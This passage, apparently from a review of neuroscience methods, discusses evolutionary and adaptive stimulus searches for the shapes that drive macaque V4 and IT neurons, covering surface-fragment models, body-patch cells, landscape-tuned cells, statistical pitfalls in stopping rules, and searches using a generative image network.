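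In a typical second generation, only 4 of the 50 shapes descend from the top tenth, so the search is likely to need more recording time to find a strong stimulus than one that breeds only from the best shapes. The choice between them depends on whether the experimenter wants a strong stimulus or a description of the cell, because the two goals require different samples.

### Seven numbers for a piece of surface

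To describe the tuning, Yamane and colleagues divided the surface of each shape into fragments, about 240 on average, and gave each fragment seven numbers. Three are its position relative to the shape's centre of mass (left to right, bottom to top, and back to front). Two are angles for the direction the surface faces. The last two are its largest and smallest curvature, since a surface can bend differently in different directions. A ball bends outwards in every direction, a ridge bends outwards across its length but is straight along it, and a saddle bends outwards one way and inwards the other.

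A fragment is thus a point in a seven-dimensional space, and a whole shape is a cloud of about 240 points. The cell's model contains subunits, each of which is a Gaussian with its peak somewhere in this space. A subunit's response depends on the fragment that comes closest to its peak, much as in the two-dimensional model for V4. With two subunits, the predicted firing rate is

r = b₀ + G × (w₁A + w₂B + w₃AB).

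A and B are the responses of the two subunits, b₀ is the cell's baseline rate, G scales the whole response, and the three weights w set how much each term contributes.

When the product term dominates, as in the nonlinear cells of posterior IT, a high firing rate means that both fragments are present. If the cell mainly adds the two responses, a moderate rate could come from either fragment alone. Yamane and colleagues call the nonlinear signal more explicit because other cells could decode it more easily.

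Each subunit is very selective. A fragment that misses the peak by one standard deviation in all seven dimensions produces e^(−3.5), or 3 per cent, of the subunit's maximum response. In a two-dimensional model, it would produce 37 per cent. This selectivity is one reason random shapes rarely drive such a cell, and why a search concentrated on a small region gives much more information about the cell.

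One example cell shows how well the method can work. The experimenters ran two lineages from different random shapes, and the final shapes differed in overall form. In both lineages, however, the most effective shapes had sharp points and dents at the upper right, facing right. The model fitted to the first lineage predicted the responses in the second with a correlation of 0.67, and the model fitted to the second predicted those in the first with a correlation of 0.63, or about 45 and 40 per cent of the variance. The test is demanding because the two lineages are unrelated, so any resemblance between their shapes must come from the cell or from the way the computer makes shapes.

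The results for the whole sample are weaker. Of the 250 neurons tested with at least 300 shapes, 95 yielded a model that passed the statistical tests. On average, these models explained an estimated 32 per cent of the explainable variance. If the models of the other 155 neurons explained nothing, the average over all 250 would be about 12 per cent.

Only 16 of the 95 passed by predicting one lineage from another. For the other 79, the experimenters had a single lineage, so they fitted the model to four-fifths of the shapes, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. This test is lenient because a held-out shape often has a parent, sibling or descendant among the shapes used for the fit, and a close relative of an effective shape is likely to be effective too. As with the V4 silhouettes, passing the test is weaker evidence that the model can predict responses to unrelated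 shapes.

Relatedness among the shapes can also distort the fit. Suppose the first shape that drives a cell has a ridge that affects the response and a bulge that has no effect. Its descendants tend to inherit both, so the bulge is correlated with strong responses within this lineage. Morphing gradually separates the two features, but 8 to 10 generations may not be enough.

Geometry creates a similar problem that morphing cannot solve. A sharp point on a closed surface always has slopes leading up to it. The cell may respond only to the slopes or only to the tip, and Yamane and colleagues concede that they can hardly distinguish these possibilities with experiments of this kind. When they displayed their models, they therefore coloured all the surface that accompanied a fitted fragment. Even with this extra surface included, the effective regions covered only 23 per cent of an object's surface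 on average, which is good evidence that these cells are not tuned to whole objects.

All the model's subunits were excitatory, so it also could not represent an outline fragment that suppressed the cell, as some do in V4 and posterior IT.

### Removing the depth from a solid shape

Many IT cells respond well to flat pictures, so a strong response to a solid shape does not prove that depth matters. Yamane and colleagues were testing an old theory that the brain describes objects as arrangements of solid parts against newer theories that it stores several flat views of each object and learns that they belong together. To decide between these theories, they had to find out what in the image their cells were responding to. For each cell, they picked an effective, a moderately effective and an ineffective shape from the main search and changed the shapes' appearance without changing their form.

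When the researchers turned the shapes into silhouettes, the outline was enough to drive the example cell with the upper-right points, which still fired at 44 spikes a second, compared with 54 before. Another cell, which preferred shapes with a ridge facing the viewer, responded when either shading or disparity conveyed the depth, but stopped when both were removed. Most cells behaved more like the second one, and the difference between their responses to effective and ineffective shapes almost disappeared when the shapes became silhouettes.

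The loss could mean that the cells were selective for patterns of light and dark rather than solid form. To test this, the experimenters moved the light source over a range of 180 degrees both vertically and horizontally. The shading changed dramatically, but most cells kept their preferences. The experimenters also moved the shapes nearer and further away to test whether the cells were simply tuned to a certain disparity. This had little effect, as did changing the shapes' size or position on the screen.

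Each control excludes one simple explanation, and together they make a strong case, because the images contain only outline, shading and disparity information. However, the evidence comes from only three shapes per cell. A cell might in principle respond to several different shading patterns, each of which a ridge produces under a different light, though it is debatable whether this would be an alternative to responding to the ridge or a way of doing so.

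Most cells lost their preference when the experimenters rotated the objects. This does not fit the old theory, in which the description of an object turns with the object. The cells seem to signal the layout of surfaces as seen from one direction, so the brain would still have to learn which views belong to the same object.

*Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing in figure-ground segregation*, a later modelling study, compares the results of Yamane and colleagues with other recordings, in which IT cells had consistent preferences among flat caricatures of solid shapes. It concludes that IT codes both flat and solid shapes, but that it is unclear which is primary. Yamane and colleagues warn that they sampled the superior temporal sulcus more densely than the rest of IT, and that this region reportedly contains more depth-sensitive cells. The proportion of "solid" cells in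 their sample is therefore not an estimate for IT as a whole.

### Sharp curves in V4

The same laboratory had earlier tested V4 with 366 silhouettes, none of which had sharp dents. In *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues (2011) studied 165 V4 neurons in three monkeys, using outlines that evolved in response to each cell's firing. They chose this method to minimise bias, since the outlines could take on any curvature.

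The cells' responses were strongly weighted towards sharp curvature, both convex and concave. This confirms that the preference for sharp corners found in the earlier study was not just a product of the shapes used there. It also shows a preference for sharp dents, which those shapes could not have revealed.

Carlson and colleagues then asked why V4 favours sharp curves, which are rare in natural outlines. They trained simulated populations of V4 cells to represent the contours of natural objects. With no other requirement, most of the simulated cells became tuned to shallow curves. As the researchers required the code to be sparser, so that fewer cells responded strongly to any one object, the simulated cells shifted towards sharp convex and concave curves and came to match the recordings.

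If 80 per cent of a typical outline's length is nearly straight, a cell tuned to nearly straight contours will fire for almost every object, whereas a cell tuned to a sharp point at the top will fire rarely, and its firing will narrow down the possible objects much more. The match with the simulations makes sparseness a plausible explanation for the tuning, but it does not exclude others, such as that sharp points help to tell an object's parts apart.

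### Surfaces or skeletons

Yamane and colleagues described their shapes entirely by their surfaces, so their models could relate a neuron's responses only to surfaces. Theorists had long suggested describing a shape by its medial axis instead. This is the shape's skeleton, the line or sheet that runs midway between its opposite sides. The medial axis of a sausage is a line along its middle, and that of a human figure is roughly a stick figure. When a limb gets fatter, its skeleton stays much the same, but its surface curvature changes considerably.

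The surface and skeleton descriptions overlap. If a cell responds to a thin arm that points to the upper right, a surface model will fit a sharp convex fragment at the upper right, and a skeleton model will fit the end of an axis there. Either model may predict the responses reasonably well. To distinguish between them, an experimenter needs shapes whose skeleton and surface vary independently.

Hung, Carlson and Connor (2012), in *Medial Axis Shape Coding in Macaque Inferotemporal Cortex*, used adaptive sampling on 111 IT neurons in two monkeys to test directly for medial axis coding. They found cells that encoded the shape of the medial axis, or skeleton, of an object. The cells lay along a continuum from skeletal to surface coding, and most responded to a combination of both kinds of feature. Hung and colleagues suggest that such a code would suit the representation of animals, whose bodies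 have jointed limbs as well as distinctive surfaces.

Given this finding, a surface fragment fitted in the 2008 models may have stood in for part of a skeleton, which those models did not include. An evolutionary search frees the experimenter from choosing the shapes in advance, but the experimenter must still choose the dimensions that describe them, much as with a parametric set. The later modelling study on figure-ground segregation calls the evidence for medial-axis tuning in three dimensions limited, so it remains uncertain how much the neurons are tuned to surfaces and how much to skeletons.

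### From objects to landscapes

These searches all looked for the best object, but Vaziri, Carlson and colleagues (2014), in *A channel for 3D environmental shape in anterior inferotemporal cortex*, asked whether some IT cells prefer something other than an object. They showed monkeys stereoscopic images on a large screen. The adaptive stimuli ranged from small, closed objects to large, open surroundings, such as landscape-like surfaces and cave-like interiors.

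They recorded from two parts of anterior IT that anatomists regard as separate channels. In the lower bank of the superior temporal sulcus, most cells responded more to objects. In the upper part of the neighbouring gyrus, known as TEd, most cells responded more to the shape of the surroundings. Few people had expected the TEd result, because researchers had long regarded IT as the area for recognising objects, and earlier studies had located the processing of surroundings further back in the brain.

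*Representation of gravity-aligned scene structure in ventral pathway visual cortex* (Vaziri and Connor, 2016), a follow-up analysis, examined what the cells that preferred surroundings had in common. A single cell responded to several classes of shape that normally line up with gravity, such as planes tilted like a floor, planes tilted like a ceiling, and long edges like those where walls meet floors. For a given cell, these shapes tended to be consistent with the same upward direction relative to the eye. So the cell's firing does not reliably distinguish a floor from a ceiling, but it carries information about the direction of gravity.

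Searches restricted to objects could not have revealed this. A small closed object might contain a flat facet with a suitable tilt and drive such a cell weakly. The search would then have evolved objects with larger facets, and the experimenter would have reported a cell tuned to flat surfaces at a certain angle, a description that was correct for the objects shown but left out most of what drives the cell.

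### Body cells that respond to other shapes

Brain imaging has located several regions in macaque IT, called body patches, that respond more to pictures of bodies than to pictures of other objects. Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels (2017), in *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, evolved silhouettes for 77 neurons in one of these patches to see whether the most effective shapes would look like bodies.

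The experimenters first showed each cell 100 silhouettes, 40 of which were bodies of monkeys, humans, other mammals or birds. They took the five most effective silhouettes as the first parents, made four altered versions of each, and added 25 random shapes. Each later generation consisted of 32 altered shapes, 8 new random ones and 5 repeats from earlier generations. They ran an average of 9.5 generations for each cell.

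They used two rules for choosing parents. For 26 neurons, they bred from the eight shapes that had evoked the highest responses so far. For the other 51, they wanted a more even spread of responses, so they took three parents from the top fifth of the cell's response range, two from each of the next two fifths, one from the fourth, and normally none from the bottom. As a result, 12 of the 32 altered shapes in a generation descended from the top fifth. The second rule is a compromise between finding the most effective shapes quickly and measuring how the response declines as shapes change.

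The best evolved shape evoked a median of 73 spikes a second, compared with 33 for the best of the original 100 silhouettes. The comparison slightly favours the evolved shapes, because the highest of several hundred noisy averages will tend to exceed the highest of 100 even if the shapes are no better. A difference of 40 spikes a second is probably too large for this bias to explain. It suggests that an experimenter who stopped after the 100 silhouettes would have badly underestimated how strongly many of these cells could respond.

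Kalfas and colleagues asked 55 people to rate how much each shape resembled an animal or a human. The raters judged 40 per cent of the 77 most effective shapes to be animal-like, but only one of the 77 least effective. Some searches started from shapes unlike bodies and moved towards body-like ones. In one search, a corkscrew evolved into a shape with limb-like projections. But for many other cells in the body patch, the search ended with shapes that people did not see as bodies. Kalfas and colleagues conclude that these cells respond to features that bodies often contain, rather than to bodies as such.

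The starting set probably influenced the figure of 40 per cent. Of the 77 top shapes, 42 descended from body silhouettes, 24 from other silhouettes and 11 from random shapes. Bodies made up 40 per cent of the silhouettes but produced 64 per cent of the top shapes that descended from silhouettes. This excess is a sign of the cells' preference. But a shape descended from a monkey's silhouette may still look like a monkey after nine generations simply because the changes have not erased the resemblance. A search that began only with random shapes might have produced fewer animal-like results or taken longer to reach them.

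Kalfas and colleagues wanted a wide range of responses so that they could compare models. They say they were not looking for the optimal shape, which they consider impossible to find because nobody can sample the space of shapes finely enough. One model was adapted from the curvature model used for posterior IT, which adds up the contributions of contour fragments. Another gave every pixel a weight. Others used the units of artificial networks, including VGG-19, which its designers had trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

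| Model | Median share of explainable variance |
| --- | --- |
| Curvature and position of contour fragments (six subunits) | 44 per cent |
| Weighted pixels | 56 per cent |
| Units tuned to oriented edges, at a fine scale | 65 per cent |
| A deep convolutional layer of VGG-19 | 77 per cent |
| The last layer of VGG-19 | 55 per cent |

The weighted-pixel model did surprisingly well, given that no one believes an IT cell works this way. All the silhouettes had the same area and were centred on the same point, so a fixed template was often good enough. Kalfas and colleagues then tested the models on the same shapes at half the size. Cells in this patch largely keep their preferences when the size changes, but the pixel model's responses to the small shapes were almost uncorrelated with its responses to the large ones (median correlation 0.03). The deep convolutional layers kept their preferences.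 Held-out shapes from the same search had not exposed the pixel model's failure because they were the same size as the others.

The repeated shapes tested whether a cell's responses changed during the search. As the search evolves, the stimuli become more effective, which may tire the cell and weaken its response to a given shape. Responses to repeated shapes had a median correlation of 0.86 across generations, so the cells' preferences were fairly stable, but changes in the cells over time may have caused some of the variation that the models failed to explain.

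### Bias from the shape generator

An evolutionary search can find only shapes that its shape generator, the program that builds and morphs the stimuli, can make. The program that Yamane and colleagues used always deformed an ellipsoid into another smooth, closed surface. It could pull out a horn or press in a dent, but it could not make a hole, because stretching and bending cannot turn a ball into a ring. If a cell responded best to a loop, such as the handle of a cup, the search could approximate it with a curved horn but never close the loop. The program also gave each shape a single colour and no texture.

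The generator determines X, the set of stimuli over which the search maximises the response. Further generations explore X more thoroughly but do not enlarge it. The random shapes in each generation come from the same generator, so they help keep the search from getting stuck at a local maximum within X but cannot help it find a preferred stimulus outside X.

The generator also makes some shapes more often than others. If a random deformation is more likely to produce a rounded bump than a thin, flat plate, many searches will never produce a plate that could be selected. Two lineages for the same cell can then resemble each other partly because the generator tends to make the same shapes for both. Yamane and colleagues attribute similarities between lineages to the neuron, which is correct for similarities that random shapes from the generator don't already share. Comparing the evolved shapes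 with random ones can partly test this. For example, most of the surface area in the experiment was flat or gently curved, while the fitted models were biased towards sharp points and ridges, so this bias did not simply reflect what the program made most often.

The 155 neurons without an accepted model may include many whose preferred stimuli lay outside X. Yamane and colleagues recorded from the gyrus next to the superior temporal sulcus as well as from the sulcus, and some of the cells there may have preferred surroundings, a preference later found in TEd in the experiment with landscapes and caves. Others may have needed a texture or a combination of colours. But a model could also fail because the cell responded too unreliably, because the search ended before reaching effective shapes, or because suppression mattered and the model had no subunits for it. These causes are hard to tell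 apart from a failed fit alone. Yamane and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the cells they could study effectively with this method.

One remedy is a generator that can make more kinds of stimuli. Vaziri and colleagues did this by adding open surroundings, and later experimenters did it with networks that generate images resembling photographs. But the recording time stays the same. If a new generator offers ten times as many distinct kinds of shape, a first generation of 50 covers a tenth as large a share of them, and the search is more likely to begin without any shape that drives the cell.

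## Deciding when a search is finished

With any stimulus generator, the experimenter eventually has to stop and report the best stimulus found so far. Ideally the search would end at x*, the stimulus that evokes the highest response, but nobody knows in advance how high that response is. Experimenters therefore stop for other reasons, which limit what they can claim.

| The search ends when | The experimenter can claim |
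| --- | --- |
| The experimenter loses the cell or runs out of time | This stimulus drives the cell better than the others shown |
| The experimenter has shown every stimulus in a fixed set | These members of the set drive the cell best, and the response falls off among the others in this way |
| Removing any further part weakens the response | The cell needs each remaining part, as long as the other parts stay as they are |
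| Responses stop rising over the generations | This search no longer finds better stimuli with the changes it makes |
| A second, independent run reaches similar stimuli | The features they share are not accidents of one run |
| A fitted model predicts new responses | The cell will respond to further stimuli of the same kind roughly as the model predicts |

Experimenters often combine these rules. Yamane and colleagues, for example, stopped a lineage after a set number of generations and started a second one if they could still record from the cell. Two ten-generation lineages take almost an hour and a half without breaks, so the best evidence comes from the cells that were easiest to keep recording from.

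With a fixed set of stimuli, the experimenter decides before the recording how many to show, so a strong response that occurs by chance cannot end the search. Several of the other stopping rules depend on the neuron's responses, which vary from one presentation to the next.

### The best of 500 equal stimuli

Suppose a cell fires at the same average rate, 20 spikes a second, to each of 500 stimuli. The experimenter shows each stimulus five times for 750 milliseconds, so each gets 3.75 seconds of recording and an average of 75 spikes. If the spikes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of a count equals its mean, the standard deviation of this total is √75, or 8.7 spikes. Dividing by 3.75 seconds gives a standard deviation of 2.3 spikes a second for the measured firing rate.

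The highest of 500 draws from a bell curve lies about three standard deviations above the mean, so the best observed response will be near 20 + 3 × 2.3, or 27 spikes a second, and the worst will be near 13. The "preferred" stimulus seems to drive the cell twice as strongly as the least effective one, although the cell has no preference. With a single presentation of each stimulus, the best response would be near 37.

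The experimenter can correct the error by showing the winning stimulus again. Five new presentations will average about 20 spikes a second, give or take 2.3, because their noise did not affect which stimulus was chosen. The experimenter must leave out the original five, since averaging all ten would still give about 23.5. Twenty new presentations reduce the uncertainty to 1.2 spikes a second and take about 20 seconds.

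Real cells do have preferences, which makes the error smaller. Suppose the true rates vary around 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise is the same as before for every stimulus. The observed rates then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 2.3²), or 5.5, and the highest will be near 37. On average, 5²/5.5², or about 82 per cent, of its excess over the mean reflects a higher true rate, so presenting that stimulus again should give about 34. The stimulus is a good one but may not be the best of the 500, because noise may have lowered the observed rate for a slightly better one.

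The same noise makes it hard to tell when responses have stopped rising. For the cell with no preference, the best response so far will be near 25 after one generation of 50 shapes and near 27 after ten. This curve climbs quickly and then flattens, as it would if the search were nearing a maximum. The tenth generation has a one in ten chance of producing a new best response. The average response of each generation is a better guide because it does not depend on a single response that was high by chance. Even a real plateau may be temporary, since Yamane and colleagues saw responses rise gradually in some searches and in sudden jumps in others.

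An experimenter who searches by hand may stop at the first stimulus that seems clearly effective. But even if a cell has no preference, about one stimulus in 40 will, by chance, evoke a measured response at least two standard deviations above the cell's true rate. An experimenter who stopped there would find an apparent preferred stimulus for almost any cell within a few dozen attempts.

Choosing the stimulus with the largest measured response can also make a cell look less selective. Kobatake and Tanaka divided a cell's largest response to a simple stimulus by its response to the critical feature, and called the cell "mature" if the ratio was below 0.25 and "immature" otherwise. If a cell fires 50 spikes a second to its critical feature and 10 to each of the 32 simple stimuli, its true ratio is 0.20. With five one-second presentations of each stimulus, noise will make the best simple stimulus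 seem to evoke about 13 spikes a second, which raises the ratio to 0.26 and puts the cell in the "immature" group. Noise in the response to the critical feature could move the ratio in either direction.

### Losses too small to notice

In Tanaka's reduction procedure, the experimenter must judge how much weakening of the response to tolerate, because IT responses are graded. Tanaka and colleagues described their cells' selectivity for the optimal stimulus as "rather sharp, although not absolute".

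Suppose a picture evokes 20 spikes a second and a simplified version evokes 18. With ten one-second presentations of each, the difference of 2 is about equal to its own standard error, so the experimenter will usually see no reliable loss and accept the simplification. If the next step loses another 10 per cent, the comparison is between 18 and 16.2, which is no easier to detect. After five such steps, the cell fires at

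20 × 0.9⁵ = 11.8 spikes a second,

or 59 per cent of the original rate, although no single step seemed to matter. The experimenter would report a feature that evokes little more than half of the response it is supposed to preserve.

Comparing every version with the original picture keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed. The difference in response grows to two standard errors after the second step and nearly three after the third, so the experimenter can go back before much is lost. Any accumulated loss would have shown up in Tanaka's water-bottle example, because its figures are fractions of the response to the full picture.

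Picking the best of several stimuli at each step makes the problem worse. An experimenter might draw five simplifications of the same picture and keep whichever evokes the strongest response. If all five truly evoke 18 spikes a second, the strongest measured response will be about 19.6, nearly the same as the original's 20. The experimenter can avoid this by comparing the chosen version with the original in new trials before going on.

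### A cell that changes during the search

A simplified stimulus can be compared with the original only if the cell is in the same state when it responds to each. Suppose the experimenter measured the response to the original at the start, and the cell has since become 20 per cent less responsive. A simplification that makes no difference will then appear to reduce the response by a fifth.

Presenting stimuli in blocks creates the same problem on a smaller scale. If two stimuli would each evoke 50 spikes a second in a fresh cell, but responsiveness falls by 2 percentage points with every presentation, showing one stimulus five times and then the other five times gives averages of 48 and 43. Alternating them gives 46 and 45, and a random order removes the remaining difference on average.

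Interleaving helps less in an evolutionary search, because the stimuli become more alike as the search converges. DiMattina and Zhang point out that a cell's response may weaken over a long series of similar stimuli, and that published searches have shown this effect. Mixing in random stimuli may reduce it, but takes recording time.

Adaptation can also produce a false plateau. Suppose the response a fresh cell would give to the best shape rises from 40 to 50 spikes a second over several generations, while the recorded cell loses 20 per cent of its responsiveness. The experimenter will observe 40 spikes a second throughout and may conclude that the search has finished. Repeating the best shape from the first generation would reveal the mistake, because it would now evoke only 32 spikes a second, compared with 40 for the newest shapes. Kalfas and colleagues included repeated shapes in each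 generation, which let them check for such changes.

This correction assumes that adaptation weakens all responses by the same factor. In *Neuronal Population Activity in Macaque Visual Cortices Dynamically Changes through Repeated Fixations*, monkeys chose which objects in an image to look at. When they looked at the same object repeatedly, firing rates in V1, V2 and IT fell and individual neurons became more selective. If something similar happens during a search, the tuning measured at the end may be narrower than the cell's initial tuning.

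Some changes in response persist even when stimuli are interleaved. Tanaka describes recordings by Miller and colleagues at the border between TE and perirhinal cortex, a neighbouring region involved in memory. The cells' responses to a new stimulus gradually fell as it became familiar, even when several other stimuli intervened. Tanaka also cites Rolls and colleagues, who found that responses to faces changed fairly quickly after they introduced a new set of faces, with some responses rising and others falling. In a reduction, the original picture becomes more familiar each time the experimenter uses it for comparison, while each simplified version is new. If novelty strengthens the response, the simplified versions will seem more effective than they are.

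DiMattina and Zhang therefore suggest replacing f(x) with f(x, h(t)), where h(t) is the cell's history of stimuli and responses up to time t. A cell's preferred stimulus may then depend on which stimuli were shown recently. They do not think this rules out a successful search, because adaptation is weak in many neurons and several adaptive searches have succeeded despite it. But an experimenter who reports a preferred stimulus without testing it again after other stimuli, or on another day, has not shown that the preference is stable.

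### What would prove a global maximum

Even with no noise and a perfectly stable cell, an experimenter cannot prove that a search has found the best stimulus. DiMattina and Zhang write that without prior knowledge about a neuron, nothing constrains what its optimal stimulus might be. However many stimuli the experimenter tests, the neuron might respond much more strongly to one that was never shown.

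Proving that no untested stimulus would evoke a much stronger response requires an assumption about how quickly the response can change from one stimulus to the next. Suppose an experimenter tests a bar at 18 orientations, 10 degrees apart, and knows that the firing rate cannot change by more than 1 spike a second per degree. Every untested orientation is within 5 degrees of a tested one, so none can evoke a response more than 5 spikes a second above the best observed. A grid with 18 values in each of seven dimensions has 612 million stimuli, which would take 19 years to show at one a second. For complex shapes, the experimenter also does not know how quickly the response can change.

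If two runs of a search reach similar stimuli, that is good evidence that the shared features matter to the cell, but weak evidence that no other features matter more. Suppose a cell has two separate groups of effective shapes, and nine runs in ten end in the less effective group. Two runs will both end there 81 per cent of the time, and their agreement will make the result look secure. To have a 95 per cent chance of reaching the better group at least once, the experimenter would need 29 runs, or about 20 hours of recording.

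Predicting new responses is the most informative of the tests, because it covers weak stimuli as well as strong ones. Experimenters can also use it to decide when to stop adding detail to a model. Yamane and colleagues tried models with one to five subunits and 13 to 47 adjustable parameters. In the cells with two runs, models fitted to one run predicted the other best when they had two subunits. More complicated models would have fitted the original responses more closely, but partly by fitting noise.

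Fitting a model is also a search, and it can settle on a poor local solution. Yamane and colleagues repeated each fit from an average of 93 starting points, taken from the surface fragments of the three most effective shapes, and kept the best result. This reduces the risk, but the starting points again depend on which shapes happened to evoke the strongest responses.

How much a successful prediction shows depends on which stimuli were tested. *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons* describes an IT site that preferred monkey faces to human faces, and identifies a feature made of four edges that best matched its responses. The correlation was significant in every tested subsample of 52 of the 104 object images, including complementary halves of the set, so it did not depend on a few unusual images. But every subsample came from the same 104 images, so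 these tests don't show how the site would respond to other kinds of images.

A model can even predict well and still be wrong about the maximum. DiMattina and Zhang illustrate this with a single intermediate unit that receives a stimulus x through a weight w and passes its output on through a weight v. If its output grows as the square of its input over the range tested, the response is

v × (wx)² = vw²x².

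Only the product vw² affects the response, so a model with w = 1 and v = 4 makes the same predictions as one with w = 2 and v = 1. If the unit's output levels off at 1 for stronger inputs, however, the response can rise to 4 in the first model but only to 1 in the second. An experimenter who used only weak stimuli could keep confirming either model on new weak stimuli without ever learning how strongly the cell can fire. DiMattina and Zhang recommend choosing stimuli during the experiment that distinguish between such models, rather than using random ones.

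### A theorem about interior peaks

Prior knowledge about a neuron's inputs can narrow down where the best stimulus lies. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem for networks arranged in layers, which holds under three conditions:

- No layer has more units than the one before it.
- Every unit's output rises whenever its total input rises.
- The connection weights between layers are non-degenerate, which here means that no unit's list of weights is a combination of the lists of other units in its layer.

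Under these conditions, the response cannot peak inside the set of allowed stimuli, so the best stimulus must lie on the set's edge.

The two-receptor example at the start of the report showed, in the simplest case, why some small change in the stimulus always raises the firing rate. In a deeper network, the argument works backwards from the recorded neuron. At least one of its input weights is not zero. Multiplying each weight by the slope of the corresponding unit, which is positive, therefore leaves at least one nonzero value. Multiplying these values by the weights that lead into that layer gives the effect of each unit in the previous layer on the response. These effects cannot all be zero, because the previous layer is at least as large and the weights are non-degenerate. Repeating these steps down to the inputs shows that at least one input affects the firing rate, so a small change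 to that input in the right direction raises it.

A layer that widens can break the argument. Let a single input x feed two units, whose outputs are g(x + 1) and g(x − 1), where g(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is an S-shaped curve that always rises. The recorded neuron is excited by one and inhibited by the other, so its drive is

g(x + 1) − g(x − 1).

The neuron's response is 0.46 at x = 0 and 0.22 at x = 2 and x = −2. It has a true peak in the middle, although every unit's output rises with its input. The two opposing effects cancel at x = 0, which requires more units than inputs.

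When the theorem holds, the preferred stimulus depends on the limits the experimenter sets. For example, a cell might respond as 3x₁ + 4x₂ to two inputs, measured relative to a grey background. If each input can vary between −5 and 5, the best stimulus is (5, 5). If the experimenter instead limits the total power, so that x₁² + x₂² is at most 25, the best stimulus is (3, 4). Both stimuli lie on the edge of their allowed sets, and neither is more truly the cell's preference. The limit on total power at least gives more strength to the input with more influence, whereas separate limits push every input to its extreme, however small its effect on the cell.

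The theorem also affects how to interpret the result of a search over shapes. A cell can have a genuine peak in curvature or position, because those dimensions are not raw inputs. But if the theorem's conditions hold and the pixels are not already at their limits, some small change in pixel brightness would raise the response above that peak. The generator cannot make that change, so the reported shape is only the best of those it can produce.

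Knowing that the preferred stimulus lies on the edge of the grid does not make it much easier to find. With ten values in each of three dimensions, 488 of the 1,000 stimuli lie on the edge. In six dimensions, almost 738,000 of a million do, so testing only those would leave out about a quarter of the stimuli.

DiMattina and Zhang describe another approach that does not require a peak. The experimenter chooses a firing rate and looks for all the stimuli that evoke it, which together form an iso-response surface. One study did this in V1 with signals from the three types of colour receptor in the eye. About half of the neurons had flat surfaces, as expected of cells that add their inputs. The others had curved surfaces. Some of these were cup-shaped, which indicated sensitivity to a narrow range of colours. The surfaces distinguish cells for which a search for the strongest response might find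 similar colours. So far the method has worked only with two or three dimensions, which is too few to describe the shapes that drive IT neurons.

It is uncertain how often the theorem's conditions hold in V4 and IT, partly because the number of neurons can increase greatly from one stage of the visual system to the next. DiMattina and Zhang reply that only the functional network matters, meaning the units through which the stimulus affects the recorded neuron, and that the number of these units can fall from stage to stage even where the total number of neurons rises. This network need not be a literal circuit, as long as it describes the neuron's responses correctly. They also report that the theorem applies to standard models of the ventral stream, and that models in which neurons divide one another's responses can be rewritten to fit it. Still, an IT cell may collect signals from many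 V1 cells tuned to different orientations at the same place. If its responses depend on more such signals than there are inputs from that place, they could peak inside the set.

The condition that output always rises with input can also fail. A unit that squares its input responds equally to −2 and 2 and least to 0, so a neuron inhibited by several such units could respond most to a stimulus in the middle of the range. A unit's output also stops changing with its input when the unit is below its threshold or has reached its maximum rate, which can create a flat region where many stimuli evoke the same response.

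Weights that nearly cancel may be the most common complication, since neighbouring cells in IT often have similar preferences. If two cells with almost the same inputs have opposite effects on a third, some change in the stimulus will still raise the third cell's response, but perhaps by only 0.1 spikes a second. At a base rate of 20 spikes a second, an experimenter would need about 16,000 one-second presentations of each of the two stimuli to separate the mean responses by two standard errors. That would take nearly nine hours of recording.

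## Testing the older answers with images from generative networks

Even without proof that a stimulus is the best one, experimenters can look for a better one among images that earlier searches could not produce. Ponce and colleagues did this by keeping the evolutionary search but replacing the hand-built shape program with a generative network trained on photographs to make images. Its images can contain several colours, textures, a whole object or no clear object, so experimenters can use them to test the earlier answers, which rested largely on silhouettes, shaded solids and simplified pictures.

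### A trained network in place of a shape program

The network turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called an image code, into a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Its designers trained it on more than a million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It learned to rebuild each photograph from the activity that the photograph caused in AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into classes. Random changes to pixels mostly produce noise, whereas random changes to a code tend to produce an image with the outlines, colours and shading of a photograph, even if it shows nothing recognizable. Ponce and colleagues reasoned that because the brain also learns from natural scenes, the images its neurons prefer are likely to share the statistics of those scenes.

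The search works on the codes:

1. Make 40 codes that produce blurred grey textures, and show each image once, for 100 milliseconds.
2. Rank the codes by the firing rates that their images evoke.
3. Copy the ten best codes unchanged into the next generation.
4. Make 30 new codes from pairs of parents, with one parent contributing three-quarters and the other a quarter.
5. Change each number in a new code with a probability of one in four, by a random amount.
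6. Repeat for up to 250 generations.

Codes that evoke stronger responses become parents only somewhat more often. A code whose response is one standard deviation above its generation's average is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely to be a parent as an average code.

A run of 250 generations tests 7,510 different images, about 15 times as many as ten generations of solid shapes. The experimenters can test this many because they show each image only once per generation. A cell that fires 20 spikes a second produces an average of 2.6 spikes in the 130-millisecond counting window, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a mediocre image can easily rank high by luck. Copying the ten best codes into the next generation reduces this problem, because their images are tested again and a code that ranked high by luck would need more luck to stay in the top ten.

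Five monkeys had arrays of up to 32 fixed electrodes in posterior IT, central IT or both, and the experimenters recorded from a sixth through a chamber over central IT. Some signals came from single cells, while others pooled the spikes of several neighbouring cells. A search based on a pooled signal may produce an image that excites all of these cells fairly well rather than one that excites a single cell as strongly as possible.

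The experimenters also ran six searches in V1 of a seventh monkey, where they could check the results against orientation tuning measured with gratings. The orientations in the part of each evolved image that covered the receptive field had a mean correlation of 0.59 with the measured tuning, compared with about zero for shuffled data.

### Against thousands of photographs

Responses to the evolved images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 searches in IT. The searches started from grey textures, so this rise alone is not impressive. A harder test was to compare the evolved images with the reference photographs that the experimenters mixed into each search. The strongest response to an evolved image differed significantly from the strongest response to a reference photograph in 25 of the 46 searches, and the response to the evolved image was higher in 24 of these. In the other 21, the difference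 was not significant. Each generation contained as many reference presentations as evolved ones, so chance was about equally likely to inflate either maximum.

Only one site responded significantly more strongly to photographs than to the evolved images, and the difference was small, at four spikes a second. The photographs showed a person who looked after the animals and wore a mask and gown, and the image evolved for that site resembled this person. The photographs were in the comparison set only because the experimenters had thought to include pictures of people the monkeys knew.

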